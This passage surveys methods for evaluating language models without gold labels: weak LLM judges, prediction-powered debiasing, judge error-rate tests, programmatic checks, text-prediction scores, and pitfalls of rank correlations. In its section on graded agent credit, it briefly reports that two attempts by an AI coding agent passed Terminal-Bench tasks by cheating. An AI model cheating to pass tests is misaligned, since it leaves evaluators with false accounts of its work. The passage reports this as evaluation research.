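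The argument is strongest where judging an answer and producing one are nearly the same task, as in search. It is weaker for mathematical proofs, which can be much harder to find than to check. A judge may recognise a proof it could not have written, so the limit is its ability to check proofs. Soboroff also accepts that a judge can provide a useful measurement if it knows more than the systems it grades, for example from having seen human relevance judgments for the same search topics.

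## Judges weaker than the models they grade, and what a few human labels buy

A judge that is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers can rank a model with 90% accuracy above one with 95% accuracy, no matter how many questions the tester asks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* and work out how much a small sample of human labels can help.

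### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. Model A gets 90 right and model B gets 95, and both are right wherever the judge is. The tester has no answer key, so the tester grades both models against the judge's answers. A matches the judge on the 80 questions the judge got right and on the 10 that A got wrong, because the judge chose the same wrong answers, so A scores 90. B matches on the same 80 but shares only five mistakes with the judge, so it scores 85.

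The general proof is just as short. Let the judge's accuracy be j and the model's be a. They give the same answer on the share j of questions where both are right and on the share 1 − a where both are wrong, so the measured score is

j + 1 − a.

Every point of real improvement therefore costs the model a point. A perfect model would score 80%, the lowest score possible under these conditions.

Real models won't be right on every question that the judge gets right, but Dorner and colleagues cite research showing that a better classifier is mostly better question by question. The reversal can also still happen when there are some exceptions. When B corrects one of A's mistakes, B's measured score rises if the judge got that question right and falls if the judge got it wrong. B therefore scores below A once more than half of its corrections are on questions the judge gets wrong. This is a particular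 risk for frontier models, whose improvements are likely to be on hard questions.

Having more answer options weakens the effect, because a model and the judge can then both be wrong but choose different answers. If they still chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, as models did on one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, A would score 86% and B 83%, which is still the wrong order.

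Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU. They simulated a series of increasingly accurate models by correcting more and more of Claude Sonnet's mistakes, then graded them against GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate. In a more realistic test, they graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which were 79% accurate. Both rankings differed greatly from the true ones, although the second was not a complete reversal.

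A judge's accuracy matters less here than which questions it gets wrong. The team also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and the ranking barely changed. With such a judge and two-answer questions, A would score 58% and B 59%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from five points to one, so the tester needs many more questions to detect it.

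### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Testers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In the example above, the judge's verdicts on both models are correct 80% of the time, yet it scores A accurately and B ten points too low. The agreement rate doesn't show which way the judge errs, or whether it errs the same way for every model.

If a judge agrees with people on a share g of a model's answers, its score for that model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − g. Suppose a judge has 95% agreement on each of two models, which are right 88% and 94% of the time. The first would score 93% if the judge's only mistakes were accepting wrong answers, and the second would score 89% if its only mistakes were rejecting right ones. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − g), which is ten points here. For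 two leading models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

Reported agreement is usually well below that. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, grades answers with Qwen3-32B, a small open model. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers by GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's score on those answers could be off by up to about seven points in either direction. The real error may be much smaller, since false approvals and false rejections partly cancel out. But because the sample came from one model, it can't be used to check whether the judge treats other models the same way.

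Agreement is also easy to inflate. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with people on 90% of the model's answers. Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that approves everything then scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

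Instead of trusting the judge, the tester can measure its error and subtract it. People label a small random sample of n answers, and the judge grades these and a much larger number N of other answers. Let y be the human label and v the judge's verdict, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate of the model's accuracy is

(average of v over the N answers) + (average of y − v over the n answers).

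For example, suppose the judge approves 84% of 20,000 answers. People and the judge both grade a further 400, of which people approve 90% and the judge 85%. The judge is five points too strict on that sample, so the estimate is 84 + 5 = 89%. This form of debiasing is called prediction-powered inference. On average, it gives the right accuracy whatever the size or cause of the judge's bias, including self-preference. However, the tester must measure the error separately for each model, because a judge may be strict with one and lenient with another.

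The formula can be rearranged so that the estimate equals the human average on the small sample, 90%, minus the judge's approval rate on that sample, plus its approval rate on the large set. The judge's approval rate was one point higher on the small sample than on the large set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good answers, so the estimate drops by one point. If the judge is poor, this adjustment may only add noise, so the tester can multiply it by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge.

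When N is very large, the variance of the weighted estimate is

[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, v) + λ² Var(v)] / n.

It is smallest when λ = Cov(y, v)/Var(v), which leaves

(1 − r²) Var(y) / n,

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. Human labels alone give a variance of Var(y)/n, so the judge makes each label worth as much as 1/(1 − r²) labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526. Collecting more verdicts cannot raise this limit, because the formula already assumes an unlimited supply. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with right-or-wrong scores, as long as the tester samples at random and uses only the labels and verdicts.

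### Why the gain stops at two

Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate at grading a model's answers than the model is at answering, r² is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the effective number of human labels.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading the answers, as many as the model made in answering. The most useful judge of this kind rejects all 100 wrong answers and makes all its mistakes on right ones. It approves 800 answers, all of them right, and rejects 200, half of which are right. The approved answers need no human labels, but each rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and only human labels can determine which.

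With 400 human labels and no judge, the standard error for a model with 90% accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Doubling the effective number of labels would reduce it to about 1.06 points, but the proof limits the increase to a factor of twice the model's accuracy, here 1.8, which gives a standard error of 1.12 points. The 95% margin then falls from about 2.9 points to 2.2, which is still too wide to separate two leading models one point apart.

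The gain nearly vanishes in the case that causes the reversal. When a model is right on every item the judge gets right, the judge can increase the effective number of labels by at most 12.5%. For model A in the first example, 400 labels with the judge would be about as precise as 405 without it. Debiasing would still rank A and B correctly, but almost all the information would come from the human labels.

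### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues used correlations between judges' verdicts and correct labels to calculate the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of labels needed. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and it was often far lower. With GPT-4 judging answers on MT-Bench, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

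Letting the judge express uncertainty helps a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the factor rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. Analysing each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately made little difference. The factor exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, and in none when GPT-4 judged Claude.

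Other researchers' results are similar. A 2018 study that debiased older automatic measures of text quality reduced the number of labels needed by about 10%. In later work, adding a language-model judge rarely helped more than collecting 50% more labels would have, and never as much as doubling them. So a test that needs 1,000 expert labels to compare two frontier models will probably still need more than 600 with a judge.

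The same idea can improve leaderboards based on human votes, where rankings are often very uncertain. On one Arena leaderboard for mathematics in October 2026, the data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt debiasing to such sites, which choose the next pair of models partly based on earlier votes. Their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the factor of two, because the method also saves money by choosing cheaper comparisons. They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep sending some randomly chosen pairs to people.

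Testers can also allocate their human labels more carefully. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a method for calculating how many human ratings a study needs before it begins, and recommends collecting more of them for the kinds of answers where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly.

One can also debias the difference between two models' scores directly, which may be more precise than estimating each score and subtracting. But each pair of models then gets its own weights, so the results may form a cycle instead of a ranking.

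### Estimating the judge's error rates

A hospital may care less about a model's exact accuracy than about whether it fails on fewer than, say, 10% of questions. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this kind of decision. The tester uses a human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge flags real failures (t) and how often it flags good answers by mistake (f). If the model's true failure rate is R, the judge should flag a share

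f + (t − f)R

of its answers. With t = 90% and f = 5%, a model that fails on exactly 10% of questions would have 13.5% of its answers flagged. A flag rate well below 13.5% is therefore evidence that the model meets the standard.

How far below depends on how precisely the tester knows t and f. Suppose the tester has 400 human labels, 20 of them for failures, and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge, and accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail. The judge must then flag no more than 11.4% of the answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 7.6%. With the human labels alone, the cut-off would be 7.5%, so the 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing. If the tester knew t and f exactly, the cut-off would be a true failure rate of 9.3%. Feng and colleagues call this kind of loss the "oracle gap". More human labels narrow it, but some gap remains as long as the tester has to estimate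 the judge's error rates.

They also derive when adding the judge's verdicts makes the test more likely to pass a good model than using human labels alone. The rarer the failures, the better the judge has to be. The judge in this example isn't good enough for a model that fails on 5% of questions, so the tester would do better to use the human labels alone.

Both sets of answers must come from the same model and the same mix of questions, and the test treats the human labels as correct. Singh and colleagues found that judges can be less accurate on newer models' answers, so reusing error rates from an older model to avoid collecting new labels could pass a model that should fail.

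In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, debiasing usually did better than this test at recognising models that met the standard. The test's advantage is that a tester can see whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms, and choose another judge accordingly.

### Setting bounds on those rates

With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by restricting the rates to a plausible range. Within that range, the method looks for the values of t and f that, together with a failure rate, make all the observed labels and verdicts most likely.

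In these experiments the bounds come from the human-labelled sample, though they could also come from outside knowledge of the judge. If the judge flagged 18 of 20 known failures, the method keeps t between about 78% and 94%, a range with a 75% probability of containing the true value. More labels narrow the range.

The bounds make the estimate less variable but can bias it, because the true rate may lie outside them. When failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate causes more bias than an equally large mistake about the missed-failure rate, 19 times as much at a failure rate of 5%. With few labels, the lower variance can be worth the bias. But if fixed bounds are wrong, the bias remains as data accumulate, and a method without bounds eventually does better.

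On toxic comments and unsafe replies, the bounds reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as debiasing, roughly the same as having 10% more labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and using separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

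The factor-of-two theorem covers unbiased methods, so it doesn't strictly apply to a method that accepts some bias. But bounds taken from the same labelled sample add no new information about the judge, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this double use. The main experiments in both papers also used judges with more parameters than the models they graded. These experiments show that a few labels can be enough to make good use of a bigger judge, but they are weak evidence about grading the strongest models.

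### Questions the judge cannot answer

All these methods become more useful as the judge's verdicts improve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested when a judge can be trusted, using 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models then served as judges.

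Judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers, using its own answer as a reference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. GPT-4o was the best of the six models on the finance questions, but it answered only 68% of them correctly. Its verdicts were therefore close to chance on almost a third of the test, on the same questions where a better model would show its advantage.

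Giving the judges a reference answer written by an expert improved every judge and recovered much of the lost agreement. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one. The correctness of the reference mattered most. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

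Unverified reference answers are risky. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

This kind of grading still needs human labels, because each reference answer is one. But once the answers are written, a judge can use them to grade any number of models without further expert time. The finance questions and their answers took about an hour each to write and check, or roughly 160 hours in all.

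### Where the limit does not apply

The factor of two rests on the assumption that grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. Grading is often much easier with a correct reference answer, because the judge only has to compare two texts. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), labels that a model produced in this way matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 answers.

Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to better judges. If a judge makes a fraction ε of the mistakes that the evaluated model makes, the limit on how many labels each human label can be worth rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, if the judge errs on 2.5% of answers and the model errs on 10%, each human label could be worth up to eight. A judge with 97.5% agreement is still guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than five points apart, so a few human labels remain useful for comparing models with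 closer scores.

The limit can also rise without a reference when a task is easier to check than to do, or when the judge has tools the model lacked, such as a program that tests the model's code. Developers with plenty of labelled examples can train a specialised judge. A stronger model is available to judge many open-weight models, although in the MMLU tests with yes-or-no verdicts the judge had to be much stronger before the saving exceeded a factor of two.

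The theorem does apply to other cheap substitutes for expert labels, including crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they grade. It is also a reason for caution about the claim that peer prediction works with weak experts. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on individual answers, the best correlation between score and correctness was 0.19. Debiasing with those scores would make 100 human labels about as useful as 104 labels alone.

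## Checks that need neither annotators nor judges

A judge that is no better than the model it grades adds little to a small set of human labels. Testers can avoid judges when they can check answers against something outside the models. For example, they can run a program against tests or compare a rain forecast with the actual weather. People still have to decide what such a check measures, and every kind of check misses something.

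| Check | What settles it | What people had to specify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Whether the program passes the tests | The tests | Faults the tests don't cover, and good solutions they wrongly reject |
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows from the rules | The problem, translated into a formal language | Correct arguments that the model can't formalise |
| Speed or contest score | A measured quantity | The tasks and the measure | Unmeasured qualities, such as readable code |
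| Game | Who wins under the rules | The game and the opponents | Skills the game doesn't need |
| Forecast | What happens | The question and the rule for settling it | Anything that no event will settle |
| Text prediction | What somebody actually wrote | The choice of texts | Whether the model is truthful or follows instructions |

### Programs that pass or fail

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published results from eight benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task in many steps. Most of these benchmarks score an agent's whole attempt as a pass or a fail. They sorted the ten best agents on each benchmark into groups whose members' results were statistically indistinguishable.

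On SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had already reported faulty tests, all ten fell into one group, with scores within 3.6 points of each other, although 9% of the tasks had not been solved by any of them. For the median agent, a stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the fixes that had passed the original tests. Correcting the scores for this reduced the leading group among the top 30 agents from 23 to five, so better tests helped identify the best agents. They did not help rank agents with close scores, because the correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores differed, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

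### Credit for beating the reference

A pass also doesn't show how good a solution is. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time but reports only whether it is below a threshold.

Dong and colleagues propose keeping the number. Let J be the measured quantity, such as speed, with one value for a baseline and another for a reference solution by an expert. An attempt that passes the basic tests scores

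log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. An attempt that fails them scores 0. The logarithm makes the score independent of the unit, and it makes credit add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. The maximum stops one task from dominating the average.

Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and the expert's version takes 20, which is four times as fast. A model that cuts the time to 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. With a pass mark set at the expert's time, the last two would get the same result.

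The table gives the number of distinguishable groups among the top ten models (or among all seven models on SWE-fficiency). More groups mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Groups with pass or fail | Groups with graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 48% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 71% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36% | 4 | 4 |
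| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 11% | 4 | 3 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that much of the saturation in agent benchmarks comes from the scoring rather than easy tasks. Their best evidence is from ALE-Bench. When a pass meant matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten tied, but graded credit separated them. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level split the newer models into two groups but left 89% of the older models with a score of zero on every contest, whereas graded credit ranked both generations.

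However, ALE-Bench already awards graded scores, and the researchers created the tie themselves to see what a pass mark would do. On MLE-bench, which officially scores by pass or fail, graded credit made the ranking coarser. The results support only the narrower conclusion that graded credit helps once many attempts beat the reference.

The team also ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task, and recorded the numbers that the tests normally discard. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had tied on passes. On one task that all three passed in every attempt, Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it 1.3 times faster. Over all 13 tasks, graded credit separated only one of the three tied pairs, and that difference was not significant among passing attempts alone. The numbers were also useful for spotting cheating,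 because two attempts by the fourth model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had passed by cheating and both produced conspicuous values.

Many tasks have no such number. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and the team found no tasks that do so in samples totalling 80 from SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Somebody would have to rewrite the other tasks around something measurable to grade them by degree.

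### Games and forecasts

In a game such as chess, the rules decide who won, and the Bradley-Terry formula can turn the results into a ranking. Games between models are also hard to saturate, since a stronger model can always play another strong one. But the results show only that one model beats another, not that either plays well, and skill at chess is weak evidence of skill at anything else.

Forecasts can be scored against what happens, as in the tests by Paleka and colleagues, but a tester needs many events to tell similar models apart. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first has the better Brier score on average, 0.21 compared with 0.22, but its lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 unrelated events. Questions about next week can supply that many quickly, but the models will be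 obsolete before questions about the next decade can be scored.

### Predicting newly written text

Text that somebody has just published can settle a model's predictions immediately. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, that token costs −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 costs 6. The total is also about the number of bits that a compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions, so better prediction means better compression. Dividing by the size of the text gives

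bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text).

In English, each letter or space normally takes one byte, so "rain fell" takes nine. Suppose model A splits it into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/64 and 1/8. Its loss is 6 + 3 = 9 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Model B splits the same text into three tokens, with probabilities of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/2, for a loss of 11 bits, or 1.22 bits per byte. Model A predicted the text better. Averaging per token would rank B first, with 3.7 bits to A's 4.5, only because B splits the text into smaller pieces.

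Scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that a character takes two bytes in Arabic and three in Chinese, so a byte covers a different amount of text in each language.

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 models on 7,000 texts collected in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. A model whose training ended before July can't have memorised an article written that month, and a tester can collect new articles as often as needed without writing any questions. This protection is incomplete because developers don't always disclose when their training data end, an article may repeat older text, and later models may train on the July texts.

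Gemma 4 31B had the best overall score, 0.48 bits per byte. It predicted news better than Qwen3.5-35B did, but mathematics papers worse. The choice of texts therefore partly determines which model scores best. A language model may also have written some of the new text, which could favour that model and its relatives. For this reason, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried to exclude model-written code from their test.

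### Whether better prediction means better answers

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks and on text from the previous year. The fewer bits per character a model needed to encode the text, the higher its average benchmark score, with a correlation of −0.93. The text had to suit the task, and how well a model predicted computer code, for example, was a much weaker guide to its general knowledge.

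Later results are mixed. When Xuyang and colleagues repeated the programming part with newer models, they found no clear relationship. After briefly training every model to write answers in the required format and using a wider range of programming tests, they again found a correlation, of −0.96, but with the logarithm of the benchmark score. The models' trouble with answer formats had evidently hidden part of the relationship.

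Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.88 between compression of technical text and accuracy on MMLU. But the models ranged from under 1 billion parameters to more than 30 billion, and size accounted for 91.5% of the differences in overall compression. Larger models tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that compression can rank models of similar size.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports that, among trained models with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), bits per byte was only weakly related to scores on four benchmarks, even when the researchers measured both on the same material. The tokenizer alone affects bits per byte. *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives an average of about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. At those averages, an untrained model that gives every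 token the same probability would score 10/2.4 = 4.2 bits per byte with the small vocabulary and 13/3.7 = 3.5 with the large one.

These comparisons all use base models, which have learned only to continue text. Developers then train most models further to hold conversations, which changes what their probabilities mean. Suppose writers use "rain" 60% of the time in some sentence and "snow" 40%. A base model that gives those probabilities needs 0.97 bits on average. A conversational model that gives "rain" 95% and "snow" 5% needs 1.77 bits, although both models would answer "rain" if asked for the likelier word. According to research reviewed in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), conversational training tends to narrow a model's probabilities in this way.

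*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base models with their conversational versions. Perplexity, which measures the same kind of prediction error, tracked quality among the base models but was unreliable among the conversational ones. Text prediction is therefore useful mainly to developers choosing between base models, and the public can't use it to determine which assistant gives better answers.

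### Problems that nobody had solved

A computer can sometimes check a proposed answer to a problem that has no answer key because nobody has solved it. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one with 668 rows until 2026, but a computer can check a candidate in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

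That problem belongs to FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026, each with its own checking program. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI after a team of three people and Claude found a matrix. The programs can confirm that an object works, but they can't show that no such object exists, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. Epoch also removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions.

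*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) used similar checks on 113 problems, ten of which already had solutions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13, including six that had been open. Some problems ask for an exact formula, and the program compares the formula's value with a known decimal to as many as 20 digits. A match is strong evidence for the formula but not a proof. A model can also match the digits by computing the number directly, so the researchers had a language model check for forbidden methods. Part of the score therefore depended on a judge, which rejected 50 numerically correct submissions from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

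Formal proofs avoid this difficulty and also allow a model to prove a conjecture false. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, written in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them with up to $50 of computing per conjecture. On a random subset of 100, with up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. The 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom used were much harder, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

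Two problems solved by one model and none by the others is weak evidence for ranking five models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems in every repeated attempt, so its success on them was not luck, but the other models had only one attempt at each problem. With larger budgets and several attempts, Astra solved three more. Adamczewski and Bloom record that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026.

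Requiring Lean can also make a model look weaker than it is. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement but doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. If a conjecture concerns positive numbers but the Lean version also allows zero, a model might disprove it using zero and leave the original conjecture open. AI systems translated all the conjectures in OEIS Open and 18 of the Erdős problems into Lean, so some errors of this kind are likely.

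Most unanswered questions don't allow any of these checks. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. Language models screened the proposed answers in three stages, first working out which question an answer seemed to address, then looking for errors of fact and logic, and finally judging whether the answer was correct. An answer had to pass repeated checks at every stage.

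The best model's answers passed on 15% of the questions. People then checked 91 of the 144 questions on which some answer had passed, and found correct answers to only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The team also tested six versions of the screening on questions with known answers, and four of the five models being ranked came first under at least one version. These figures date from August 2025, and newer models may screen better. Even so, a person still has to check any answer that passes such a screen, which isn't necessary for a valid Hadamard matrix.

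### Where people still have to judge

These checks cover a valuable part of what people want from models, including working software, faster programs, proofs and forecasts of events that will soon be settled, but they cover little of the rest. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no suitable measure for professional documents, and the same is true of teaching, advice and most writing. Even in mathematics, Epoch AI says that its checking programs exclude very many important questions.

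People also have to judge whether a success matters and who deserves credit for it. Epoch dropped one open problem after deciding that no solution would be worth publishing. In September 2026, it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by actively directing AI and would probably not have solved without it.

Programs can check parts of many tasks, which can save an expert's time. If a model gives tax advice, a program can confirm that the sums are right and that the cited laws exist. A similar check could have caught many of the invented references that got past the screening in *UQ*. An expert would still have to decide whether the laws support the advice and whether the advice suits the client.

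## Testing a label-free ranking before relying on it

A meta-evaluation compares a method's ranking of models with their ranking by accuracy on a labeled benchmark. If the two rankings are close, researchers assume the method will also work on unlabeled questions. However, a single measure of agreement can hide serious ranking mistakes, and the method may not work as well if the new questions differ from those in the benchmark.

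### What a rank correlation hides

The usual number is Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's places in the two rankings of n models, and no models tie, the correlation is

1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a method ranks ten models correctly except that it reverses the top three. The best and third-best models each move two places, so Σdᵢ² is 8 and the Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is 1 − 48/990 = 0.95. A tester who picks the method's top-ranked model gets the third best. If the method reverses the bottom three instead, the correlation is still 0.95, but the tester gets the best model.

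Including models that are easy to tell apart raises the correlation. If the method reverses the top five of ten models, the correlation is 0.76. Adding ten much weaker models and ranking them correctly raises it to 0.97, even though the top five are still reversed.

The correlation is also imprecise when there are few models. A value of 0.90 for ten models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98, and the interval is wider if some models are related. A tester who needs only one model should also check how much accuracy they would lose by choosing the wrong one. Picking the third-best model loses half a point if the top three score 91%, 90.8% and 90.5%, but 11 points if they score 91%, 85% and 80%, even with a correlation of 0.95 in both cases.

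### Why success on labelled questions may not carry over

Labelled benchmarks mostly contain questions with settled answers that are easy to check, and models may have memorised many of them. CoEval's correlation of 0.86, for instance, came from public science tests.

A label-free method that works on easy questions can fail on harder ones. If three models with independent errors are each right on 80% of two-choice questions, their majority answer is right on 90%. If each is right on only 45%, the majority answer is right on 43%, which makes it a worse answer key than any one model's answers.

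Newer models cause a similar problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a small share of the questions. These methods use labels, but they also rely on patterns in older models' answers. When the researchers fitted them to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions, and the exception did about as well. On models like those used for fitting, that method and the random-sample average did clearly worse than the rest, so a test on familiar models would have favoured the methods that do worse on stronger ones.

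A change in the pool can also undo an earlier validation, for example when many descendants of one base model join it.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Human verdicts are an uncertain reference when people disagree. Suppose three people judge whether answers are acceptable, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. Their majority verdict is right 90% of the time, so a model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with it 74% of the time. The model seems to agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although it is no more accurate than any of them.

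He, Shan and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* by leaving out one person at a time and comparing that person with the median of the others. They applied the method to code summaries, code readability and commit messages, which describe changes to a program. On all three, the best judge from the original study did worse overall than the left-out people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

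Testing only on disputed items gives the judge another false advantage. A tester selects these items because the human raters disagree on them, so the raters' agreement is bound to be low. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used the other raters to select disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to do better than the raters. Disputes were common. When rating how well a commit message described the change, all six raters gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases.

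Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. A rater who thinks a comment could be either toxic or harmless still has to pick one label, and a model acting as judge may hold the same view but pick the other. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the standard method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when they accounted for this ambiguity.

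### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a model can do an annotator's work:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
2. The tester sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
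3. The tester calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model, and the suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
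5. The tester repeats this for every person and corrects for making several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12 of 100 items, the person does on 20, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, the shares are 80% for the model and 88% for the person. The model wins with an allowance of 0.2, because the eight-point gap is significantly smaller than 20 points, but not with an allowance of 0.1, because the gap isn't significantly smaller than 10 points. If the comparisons with the other annotators come out the same way, the overall result depends on which allowance is chosen.

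"Replacing" an annotator therefore means that using the model is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person of the same kind, given the saving, not that the model is as good as the person or that its labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for items with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority answer, so a judge that corrects a mistake most people make scores lower. The test is also easier to pass against careless annotators, so they recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree with one another.

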